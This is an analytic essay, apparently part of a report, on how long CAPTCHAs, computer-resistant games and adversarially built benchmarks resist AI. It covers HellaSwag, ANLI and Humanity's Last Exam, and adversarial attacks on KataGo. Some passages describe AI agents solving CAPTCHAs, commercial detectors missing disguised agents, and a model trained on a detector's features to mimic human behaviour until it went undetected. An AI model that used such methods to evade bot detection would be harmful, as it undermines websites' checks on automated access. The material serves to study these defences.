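GPT-5.4 set the best general score on both dot placement and ordered clicks. Some of the improvement may come from the interface, because the models could now look at the page again after each action, whereas in *COGNITION* they answered from a single look. The models themselves also seem to have become more precise. Ding and colleagues later labelled 380 failures by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and none came from clicking at the wrong coordinates. In 57% of them, the model had misread the scene. Astra did worst on puzzles that unfold over several frames, solving 52.0% of them,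 while people solved 94.7%.

AI agents still scored lowest on dice and patch selection, but people do relatively badly on them too. People failed more than a quarter of their attempts at patch selection. On another type, a nine-picture grid like the traffic-light puzzle, the two human annotators scored 65.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.0%.

Saying that a CAPTCHA type "held" is also generous, because it depends on a high threshold for calling a type broken. Wang and colleagues call a type broken when models solve more than 40% on average, while Bursztein and colleagues use 1%. By the 1% rule, even patch selection is broken. A program that solves 12.5% of puzzles has about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in three tries. The *TuringSpace* puzzles were already broken at the start by the 1% rule, since the small open model solved 1.6% of them before any special training.

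### From answers to behaviour

A website can also judge visitors by how they reach an answer. Google claims that reCAPTCHA v3 analyses mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history, according to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*.

*HLL* tried a simple form of this. For eight of its ten puzzle types, a correct answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags also fitted the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45.0%, though it had been well behind on answers alone. However, Song and colleagues list no human score beside these, and a strict rule could lower agents' scores while also rejecting many people. A website therefore couldn't tell from these results whether the rule separates people from agents.

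In a study called CogCAPTCHA30, Roundtable compared people and AI agents on a picture CAPTCHA and 29 classic cognitive psychology tasks covering memory, perception, reasoning and decisions. People and agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini scored about the same on the CAPTCHA, but Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* reports that they differed in the order of their clicks, how often they changed direction and how many extra squares they selected. Across the 30 tasks, how closely an agent matched human scores did not correlate with how closely it matched human behaviour. The leading models also behaved less like people than a small Qwen model did.

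This suggests that behaviour may resist general progress in AI better than answers do, because a model can score higher without learning to hesitate or overshoot as a person would. However, when Roundtable trained a Qwen model to imitate people, with full knowledge of which features the detector measured and how it weighed them, the difference between human and agent disappeared. It reappeared when some features stayed hidden during training, and returned in full when the model faced tasks it had not trained on.

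Roundtable concludes that the method is robust as long as the AI doesn't know how it will be evaluated. The method therefore depends on secrecy, which von Ahn and colleagues refused to count as resistance. A website can change its hidden features, as it once changed its puzzles, but it can't easily tell when an attacker has worked them out. The experiment also covers only one trained model and comes from a company whose product relies on the result.

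Independent figures for the commercial detectors are scarce. Roundtable says reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect OpenAI's Operator agent. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares five services, including its own. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, covers a similar test by Resemble AI. Six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of the agents, while Resemble AI's new detector caught at least 98.8%. Rijo notes that the company didn't report a sample size or an error rate on humans.

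The missing false-positive rate, the share of human visits wrongly flagged as agents, matters more than the 98.8% detection rate. If agents made 10,000 of a site's million visits, a detector that caught 98.8% of agent visits and wrongly flagged 2% of human visits would stop 9,880 agent visits and 19,800 human ones, so about two-thirds of the visits it stopped would be human.

### What a CAPTCHA costs, and to whom

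Defenders of CAPTCHAs reply that a puzzle only has to raise an attacker's costs, which is the economic view that Motoyama and colleagues took. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) calls this the original premise. hCaptcha (2026), one of the largest suppliers, claims on similar grounds that its puzzles remain effective, and adds that they slow attacks.

Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, which limits how much any puzzle can cost them. Wang and colleagues report that human solvers charge 0.5 to 2 US cents per challenge and are 80 to 90% accurate, so each success costs at most 2.5 cents. The true price may be lower, because two of the three sources for the price range date from 2010, and Motoyama and colleagues found solutions selling for 0.05 cents that year. Even a puzzle that no machine could solve would therefore cost an attacker a few cents at most. Scoring behaviour doesn't obviously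 help, since a paid solver's mouse movements are human.

In 2025, paying people to solve CAPTCHAs was probably still cheaper than using AI. *Robot Visions* puts Halligan's cost at 2.4 cents per challenge, or about 4 cents per success at its 60.7% solving rate. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 would cost less than 10 cents per success on the easier types and ten to a hundred times as much on the hard ones. Those figures are for models whose providers charge by use. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that people can run on their own computers without paying such fees, and it solved 71.7% of their puzzles, slightly more than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Solving services have also begun to combine models with human workers, so the prices of the two will tend to converge on the lower one.

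A charge of a cent or two deters only attacks that earn less than that. It will stop a spammer who makes a tenth of a cent from each comment, but not a tout who expects to make $50 on a concert ticket. The economic defence is therefore stronger for comment forms and free accounts than for anything with a high resale value. It doesn't depend on people being better than machines at the task.

The same puzzle costs honest visitors more than it costs attackers. People needed between 3.1 and 42 seconds to solve the types that Halligan attempted, and an average of 33.1 seconds for the spatial puzzles, which are among the hardest for machines. If a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, 33 seconds is worth about 14 cents, several times what an attacker would pay a worker to solve the puzzle. Screening visitors first reduces the total cost to them, and hCaptcha claims that most visitors to its paying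 customers' sites never see a puzzle.

CAPTCHAs can exclude disabled people. A blind visitor can't solve a picture puzzle, and someone with a tremor may be unable to place a dot or drag a piece to within a few pixels. The puzzles that resisted AI longest require sharp eyesight and a steady hand, so choosing them for their resistance tends to shut out more disabled people. A site can offer an alternative, such as a spoken puzzle, but then an attacker can use whichever puzzle is easier for a program.

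Invisible scoring spares many visitors the puzzle but creates a similar problem. People who navigate a page with a keyboard or screen reader produce few of the mouse movements that the scoring relies on. People who clear their browsing history for privacy remove another signal and may well get extra grids, as Plesner and colleagues' program did when its browser had no history.

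## How long do games designed or enlarged to defeat computers last?

Inventors of board games seem to have a way to make them harder for every future program, which CAPTCHA designers lacked. An inventor can offer more moves per turn or use a bigger board, and the number of possible continuations soon becomes too large for any computer to check. Two inventors put up prize money on games they thought computers would play badly. Programmers won one prize after ten years and the other after twelve.

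### Arimaa

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Omar Syed thought Deep Blue had won mostly by trying out vast numbers of moves, which is not how people play. He presents his game, Arimaa, on its official site as a way to show this difference between computers and people.

Arimaa uses a chess set and an ordinary 8×8 board. The pieces are renamed and ranked by strength, from the elephant down to eight rabbits, and a player wins by getting a rabbit to the far side. Each player may set up the pieces in any order, which allows more than 64 million starting arrangements and makes memorising openings impractical. A turn consists of up to four steps, shared among the pieces as the player likes, and a stronger piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker one. A player has only about 30 possible single steps at any moment, but four in a row can be combined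 in hundreds of thousands of ways. Many of these lead to the same position, which leaves about 17,000 different moves on an average turn. *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* (Rin and Schipper, 2024) gives an average of about 35 for chess.

Syed calculated that a program checking every move, with 20,000 available per turn, would have to examine 160 million billion positions to look two turns ahead for each player. At a billion positions a second, that would take more than five years. The same look-ahead in chess covers about 1.5 million positions and takes less than two thousandths of a second. Syed forecast that look-ahead alone would not beat the best human before 2020, though he acknowledged that advances in AI could bring the date forward. He offered a $10,000 prize, open until 2020, for a program running on an ordinary computer that could beat three chosen players, playing each at least three times.

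Humans won 82 of the 97 games played from 2004 to 2014, according to the yearly scores on the Arimaa challenge page. It was hard to predict from these scores that a program would soon win the challenge. Programs won three games out of nine in both 2010 and 2012, but only one in 2013 and two in 2014. On 18 April 2015, David Wu's program Sharp won the challenge 7–2.

Like strong chess programs, Sharp looked ahead with a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. If it finds one reply to another move that would leave it worse off, it can reject that move without checking the other 16,999 replies. The program skips the most positions when it tries good moves first. If it always tried the best move first, Syed's 160 million billion positions would shrink to about 800 million, which would take less than a second to search at the speed he assumed.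 No program can order moves that well, but even a fairly good guess greatly reduces the search.

Wu got that guess by training a statistical model on thousands of games by strong players to predict which move an expert would choose. The model assigns a strength to each feature of a move, such as capturing a horse or defending a trap. It multiplies the strengths of a move's features and divides by the total for all legal moves, which gives the probability that an expert would play that move. The expert's move was in the top 1% of the model's ranking 81% of the time, and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time.

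The model took about a tenth of a second per position, so Sharp could use it only for the current position. For positions further ahead, Wu wrote rules by hand that picked out captures, threats and defences. These rules produced about 3% of the legal moves, and Sharp searched most of the rest less deeply. He also hand-wrote the thousands of lines of code that estimate who is ahead. Wu tested nearly every change by having Sharp play hundreds of games against its older versions.

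Sharp's games against its older versions gave a better warning than the matches against humans did. Between the 2014 and 2015 competitions, Sharp gained about 400 Elo points against those versions, and a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost.

Syed hoped his prize would lead to radically different methods. Sharp instead used refined versions of computer chess methods, with some learning from human games. The challenge also lasted twelve years partly because few people were working on it. David Fotland, an early leader, stopped developing his program Bomb after 2005, but it still won every computer championship through 2008.

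Wu thought some luck had probably helped Sharp. In July 2015 he still expected a team of strong humans to be the favourite in a game with a week per move. Sharp had therefore reached parity under the rules of the challenge but was not yet clearly better than the best people.

### Havannah

The Dutch game designer Christian Freeling invented Havannah in 1979. Players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal board, and win by connecting two corners, connecting three sides or closing a ring. In 2002 Freeling bet €1,000 that no program would win even one game out of ten against him within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Havannah*. He specified the "base-10" board, which has ten cells along each side and 271 in all, compared with 169 on the smaller base-8 board.

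Size was only part of Freeling's reasoning. On his website, MindSports, he attributes the difficulty to the absence of movement and capture, which means a program can't judge a position by counting pieces, as it can in chess.

Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each first move leads to a win, and then spends more time on the moves that win more often. Because it plays these games to the end, it doesn't need a formula for judging unfinished ones, and it samples the possible continuations instead of checking them all. The same method had failed in Arimaa when two programmers tried it.

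Three programs that used this method played Freeling in October 2012. He won 7–3 but lost the bet by losing the second game, and MindSports records that the programmers received the €1,000. His terms were demanding because a program with only a 7% chance of winning each game would more likely than not win at least one of the ten.

The bet therefore measures the time to a first break, which was ten years, and three wins out of ten is well short of parity. *Polygames* (2020), which describes a program that learns games by playing against itself, reports that no earlier program had beaten the best Havannah players. Its program beat the strongest of them, but on the base-8 board, so the win doesn't establish parity at the size Freeling had chosen.

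### Bigger boards

Some games have been proved to become very hard as the board grows. Rin and Schipper proved this for Arimaa in 2024, nine years after Sharp's win. They showed that deciding whether a given player can force a win from a given position on an n×n board is PSPACE-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect such problems to need far more time than any fixed power of n.

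This proof doesn't prevent computers from beating people at a game. It is about what happens as n grows, and people play Arimaa at n = 8, where the number of positions is enormous but fixed. It is also about perfect play from every possible position, whereas a program can beat a person by making fewer mistakes.

Hex shows that a program can beat strong human players at a game that hasn't been solved. Players try to connect opposite sides of a board, and deciding who can win from a given position is also PSPACE-hard. *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2020) reports that a winning strategy was known only for boards up to 10×10. Yet the *Polygames* program beat the top-rated player on the game server LittleGolem at 19×19. Larger boards do seem to have delayed computers, since *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) notes that they passed human level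 on large Hex boards only in 2020, despite sustained attention from researchers.

Go offers a more direct test of enlargement, because programs trained at the usual size can also play on bigger boards. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol on the standard 19×19 board in 2016. KataGo, a stronger program that Wu later wrote, learned by playing itself on boards from 7×7 to 19×19. It can play on larger boards because its neural network is convolutional, meaning that it repeatedly updates each point based on the points around it. The forum post *Large board go (21x21 and up)* explains that the same local rules apply on a board of any size but are not guaranteed to still produce good moves.

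Friday9i, a hobbyist, reported in March 2025 in the forum thread *Game programs for boards more than 19x19* that KataGo's standard network plays Go strongly on boards up to 25×25, but makes occasional errors up to 30×30 and frequent ones beyond that. Above 40×40, it needs almost constant human supervision to keep it from blundering or failing to move. Friday9i trained a version for large boards for over a year on three consumer graphics cards. About 85% of the training data came from KataGo's ordinary games, and the rest from new games on large boards. The retrained network won 395 of 405 games against the standard one at 29×29, and also played slightly better at 19×19. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a May 2025 version as almost always winning on boards with sides in the 30s, where the official networks "start to behave nonsensically". Both sources mention small scoring errors on the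 largest boards.

Enlarging the board defeats exhaustive search because the number of continuations multiplies with every extra turn. But a convolutional network's computation grows only in proportion to the number of points, and a 50×50 board has about seven times as many as a 19×19 one. Larger boards are also harder for people, who have more to keep track of and almost no experience at those sizes. Friday9i's figures compare programs only with each other, so they don't show how people would do. But they suggest that moving to a 29×29 board to escape computers would gain players little more than the time one hobbyist needs to retrain a network.

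### Longer puzzles

Researchers have also tried enlarging puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and puts the N − 1 back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767, but the method stays the same.

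*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models did well on small versions of such puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. They also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size where this happened. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

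Critics replied that much of the collapse came from the test. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected to grading that requires a long, flawless answer. Small error rates compound over such an answer, as they did over Asirra's twelve photos. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right 99.99% of the time and never corrects itself, an answer of 10,000 tokens is perfect only 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it almost never is. An answer can also be too long to finish. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for fifteen disks takes more than 300,000, which was more than the models could write in one answer.

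The *Comment* also found an outright error in the River Crossing tests. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. Shojaee and colleagues had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed that the original tests included unsolvable versions.

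Shojaee and colleagues answered that most models had already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves and so fits easily within any output limit. They also tested the models on Checker Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of N counters. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) gives the number of moves needed as (N + 1)² − 1, which is 120 when N is 10, compared with 1,023 for the Tower of Hanoi. The models still collapsed earlier on Checker Jumping, and telling them the method did not help. These replies make it hard to attribute every failure to length, but they do not make the results for the unsolvable versions valid.

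Results for the newest models on these puzzles are scarce. A model that can run code can easily avoid the length problem, since a few lines of code print the solution for any number of disks. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that long sequences of moves no longer defeat the best models, although a player there sees the result of each move before choosing the next. It is also unclear whether people would do well on the largest puzzles, since anyone writing out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake.

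### Strong Go programs with odd weaknesses

A program can match or beat people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. Before Sharp won, Arimaa players sometimes rescued lost games by sacrificing pieces to launch a sudden attack with a rabbit while the program took the pieces. Wu changed how Sharp evaluated such attacks, but Sharp gained only about 15 Elo points against its older versions. A rating based on ordinary games can barely reflect such a weakness, because ordinary opponents seldom exploit it.

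Go programs turned out to have a much larger weakness. In November 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described an adversary, a program trained only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Its best-known strategy, the cyclic attack, lets KataGo surround a small group of stones and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo rates the ring as very likely safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy and that it also works against Leela Zero, FineArt and other leading programs.

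KataGo's developers began repairing it in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the repaired networks defended well against the original adversary but kept losing to new ones. In the table, "visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move. The researchers estimate that it is already superhuman at 64 visits.

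| KataGo version | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repairs | original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' own, after nine rounds of repair | new cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |

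The gift attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, in a position where the rules then stop it from taking one back. More search helps KataGo against some of these attacks. *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, but only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The May 2024 result shows, however, that a better adversary can win even then.

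In the experiment in the last row, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly every adversary it had already met. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, then won 81% of its games against it. Like someone writing a program to break a new CAPTCHA, the attacker needed to find only one weakness that the defender had not closed.

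Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Cyclic attacks beat this version too, so they now suspect that the weakness comes from the training method. A program that practises only against itself may rarely encounter strategies it would never choose. People can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, whereas KataGo was trained on many examples and still lost to slight variations.

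The win rates in the table stop at May 2024, and KataGo's developers have kept working on its blind spots since then, so today's version may be harder to beat. In ordinary play it remains stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it with a two-stone handicap. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes this as the first official win against KataGo by a professional. Shin lost the first game but won the series 2–1, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Weaker players had already beaten KataGo without a handicap by using the cyclic attack, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat it.

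## Do benchmarks last longer when they are rebuilt against current models?

Tseng and colleagues kept beating KataGo because they trained each new adversary against a recent version of the program. Some benchmark designers keep their tests hard in a similar way. They build the test from questions that the best current model gets wrong, and they can search for new ones when a later model catches up. Other designers regularly replace old questions with new ones so that models can't have memorised the answers.

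Rebuilding benchmarks against current models has made them last somewhat longer, though the gain was smaller than the launch scores suggested. SWAG, an early benchmark of this kind, lasted about two months before a new model came within two points of the human score. Models took almost four years to match the human score on its successor, HellaSwag, but one model closed more than three-quarters of the gap in the first ten weeks.

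### Filtering out what a model can answer

*SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering. Each question gives a video caption and four possible next captions, one of which is real. People chose correctly 88% of the time and the best programs less than 60%. In October 2018, Google published BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia, and it soon scored over 86%.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had answered SWAG's questions. BERT still scored 75% when it saw the four endings without the caption, and 60% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. It could therefore answer most questions without knowing what had happened in the video. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had learned to recognise that model's style.

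HellaSwag repeats the exercise with a better writer and a stronger filter:

1. GPT, an early OpenAI language model, writes many wrong endings for each scene.
2. The designers split the scenes at random into two parts. They train BERT on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that BERT spots easily with ones that it finds more convincing.
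4. They split the scenes again, train a fresh copy of BERT and repeat, until its accuracy stops falling.
5. People remove any "wrong" ending that sounds right.

The model that wrote the wrong endings mattered as much as the filter that selected them. When SWAG's older model wrote them, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filtering ran. When GPT wrote them, accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Length also mattered, because a longer ending gives a model more chances to write something absurd. The designers settled on two-sentence endings for the questions they took from how-to articles.

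| Date | System | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large, the filter model | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% |
| – | People | 95.6% |

The scores come from Zellers and colleagues' public leaderboard, which they closed to new entries in November 2024. The human score is based on about 400 questions and has a margin of error of about two points. GPT-4 scored only 0.3 points lower, so March 2023 is a reasonable date for parity. The human score is also a majority vote of five workers, so a model may have matched a typical individual somewhat earlier.

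Zellers and colleagues had expected the test to last much longer without new methods. They plotted models' accuracy against the computing time used to train them and extended the line to the human score. They estimated that reaching it would take more than 100,000 years of training on a single graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. RoBERTa, which appeared ten weeks later, kept BERT's basic design but was trained for longer on more text.

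One of Zellers and colleagues' own experiments had already shown signs of this. They built a version of the how-to questions with a smaller BERT as the filter, and gave it to BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with 41% on questions it had filtered itself. They concluded that a stronger model alone was not enough to solve the task, but a modest step up from the filter model still raised the score by 22 points.

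WinoGrande filters whole questions instead of wrong answers. Its questions ask what an ambiguous word refers to, such as "it" in "The coat didn't fit in the bag because it was too thick". *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the work that introduced WinoGrande also introduced AFLite, a filtering algorithm that other researchers have since applied to existing tests.

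### Why the launch score says little about the next model

Suppose a designer starts with 1,000 questions. Model A answers 700 correctly, and the designer keeps the 300 it got wrong, so Model A scores 0% at launch. Model B is no better than A, since it also answers 700 of the original questions correctly, but it may get different ones wrong.

- If B makes exactly the same mistakes as A, it scores 0% as well.
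- If B shares 200 of A's 300 mistakes, it answers the other 100 and scores 33%.
- If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, it answers about 210 of the 300 and scores 70%, just as it did on the full set.

If A answers a share *a* of the original questions, B answers a share *b*, and both answer a share *s*, then B's score on the filtered test is (*b* − *s*) / (1 − *a*). B's score therefore depends both on how good B is and on how much its mistakes overlap with A's. The filter model, A, scores zero at launch whatever the value of *a*, so its launch score doesn't measure how hard the original questions were.

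Model A probably wouldn't stay at zero either, because language models often give different answers to the same question on different tries. If A gets 100 of the 300 questions right half the time, and missed them all on the first attempt by chance, it would score about 17% on a second attempt.

Real models of the same generation share many mistakes. HellaSwag was filtered against BERT-Large, which still got the best score at launch, while an older model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33% on HellaSwag. So a filtered test can be hard for every model that exists when it is released, and become much easier when the next model arrives.

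### Writing questions until the model fails

Filtering can only choose among questions or answers that already exist. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write new questions against a live model. In natural language inference (NLI), the reader decides whether a short passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. If a passage says that a bakery opened in 1950 and closed 20 years later, the statement "the bakery sold bread in 1975" is definitely incorrect.

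A paid writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement that fit the label. The model then gave its own answer. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third settled any disagreement. The test questions came from the confirmed failures, and the training set also included statements the model had judged correctly. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and began the next round against it.

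| Round | Model that writers faced | Its score on that round's test | Its score after training on that round's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 44.2% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 19.3% | 44.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 20.4% | 44.4% |

The scores in rounds 2 and 3 are above zero because writers faced one of several versions of RoBERTa, chosen at random. Guessing gives 33%, so the selection pushed all three models below chance.

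RoBERTa's result on the first round is a real example of the case of models A and B. With the same training data as BERT, RoBERTa scored only 1.3 points higher on SNLI, an older test of the same skill. On the questions BERT had answered wrongly, RoBERTa scored 47.6% against BERT's zero. Guessing would have scored 33%, which accounts for most of that difference. The other 14 points come from questions that misled BERT but not RoBERTa.

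On rounds 2 and 3, most of the models' gains after retraining came from clues in how people word true and false statements. Nie and colleagues trained one RoBERTa on the statements without the passages, and it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. The RoBERTa trained with the passages scored 48.9% and 44.4%.

The best overall score at launch was 55.1%, from another model, XLNet. There was no human score to compare it with. An expert reviewed 500 examples from each round and found only 3 to 4% ambiguous or debatable, so a careful reader could presumably score well over 90%.

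Later rounds also took more work to produce. The share of statements that were confirmed model failures fell from 18% in round 1 to 8 to 9% in the later rounds. The average time per usable example rose from just over three minutes in round 1 to almost six in round 2, then fell to nearly five in round 3. Writers also changed their tactics. The share of analysed examples that relied on numbers or dates fell from 38% in round 1 to under 20% in round 3. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) treats this shift as expected, because writers converge on tactics that the current model handles badly, and training on their examples then makes those tactics less effective.

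Some of the same researchers later helped build Dynabench, a web platform for collecting questions against live models. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared, over many rounds, writers who faced a regularly updated model with writers who faced a fixed model or none. Training on data from many rounds produced better models, which shortens the life of the test.

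### Humanity's Last Exam

By January 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular benchmark of exam questions. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in a paper of the same name, hoped it would be the last broad academic benchmark with fixed answers. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in return for co-authorship and a share of $500,000 in prizes. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

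Reviewers saw only questions that the current models had failed. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models for questions without pictures. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. After two rounds of human review, 2,500 went into the public set, and the organisers kept others private.

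At launch, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low partly by design, and warn that small changes near zero don't show progress. Grok 2, which had no part in the filtering, scored 3.0%, so the questions were hard for other models of that generation too. But OpenAI's o3-mini, released the same month, had different strengths that the filter had not tested for. It got 13.4% of the text questions right, compared with 7.8% for o1, mainly because it scored 18.6% in mathematics to o1's 7.4%. In the humanities it scored 5.2%, below o1's 8.8%.

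The later scores below come from two sources titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, one from AI Stats, which collects companies' own figures, and one from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | launch |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | company's figure |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | company's figure, with tools |
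| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.5% | company's figure, with tools |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis's figure |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | HLE-Diamond |

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and one did so no more than about five weeks after that. The two results for Claude Fable 5 differ by nine points, probably in large part because the company let the model use tools. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, so the last row isn't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

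Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its main index in October 2026. For that index, the original HLE lasted 21 months and was still well short of saturation when it was retired. It has no date of parity because it has no human reference score. Nobody is an expert in all of its more than one hundred subjects, and each contributor only had to know the answer to their own question.

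### Hard questions, odd questions and wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or odd, or because the answer key is wrong. A filter that keeps the questions models fail will keep all three kinds. Critics therefore object that filtered tests collect flawed questions, and the arithmetic supports them, because removing the questions models answer correctly tends to raise the share of flawed ones among those that remain.

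Suppose 2% of a pool of 10,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly. The filter keeps the 980 sound questions that the model failed, along with all 200 flawed ones, so flawed questions make up 17% of the test. A stronger model makes the problem worse. If it answers 99% of the sound questions correctly, the filter keeps only 98 of them, and flawed questions make up 67% of the test.

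Before people cleaned HellaSwag, much of the apparent difficulty of its video section came from bad questions. The filter had pushed BERT down to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the supposedly wrong endings were sensible. The designers replaced those endings and kept the questions that people agreed on most. Human accuracy then rose to 94%, and BERT's score roughly doubled to 51.7%.

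Human review largely solved this problem for HellaSwag, because anyone can judge whether an ending makes sense. Expert questions are harder to check, and HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers later estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical answers to 16 of 99 physics questions. Other hard tests have similar flaws. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited six physics benchmarks and attributed 63% of the error cases it examined to the benchmarks themselves.

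HLE's rising scores are some evidence that most of its questions are sound. A model that reasons correctly will rarely match a wrong answer in the key, so scores would have stayed low if most of the key were wrong. If about 15% of the answers are wrong, a model that works out its answers should level off at around 85%, and one that scores well above that has probably memorised the key.

*Adversarial NLI* offers some evidence, though not conclusive, that the questions don't merely exploit one model's quirks. Training RoBERTa on the adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones raised its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62% to 81%. Its scores on tests of negation and word overlap barely changed, so the adversarial examples improved some general skills but not others.

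The objection that HLE's questions are odd has become stronger over time. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answer 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions. More of the remaining difficulty now comes from obscure facts, like the one about the hummingbird's tendons. A test of expert knowledge may reasonably include such facts, but a model could miss many of them and still reason well.

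### Replacing questions on a schedule

Language models learn from web text that often includes published test questions and their answers, so a model can score well by remembering them. To address this, designers who use scheduled replacement test models on questions written after the models' training data ends, then replace those questions when newer models may have seen them. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests and records the date of each one. LiveBench draws on recent material such as mathematics competitions and news articles.

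Dated questions also help measure memorisation. If a model solves 80% of the problems published before its training ended and 60% of equally hard problems published afterwards, memory may account for the 20-point difference. Fresh questions would remove that advantage. But if next year's model solves 85% of both sets, new questions of the same difficulty won't lower its score, because it has learned to solve that kind of problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench as a legacy test, despite its schedule of new questions.

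Keeping questions private serves the same purpose and has the same limit. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found no sign that hiding test data slowed saturation across 60 benchmarks, though only four of them were private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed public and saturated questions from its test of factual knowledge and added new ones. Models scored only two points lower on average, so memorised answers were probably not a large part of their earlier scores.

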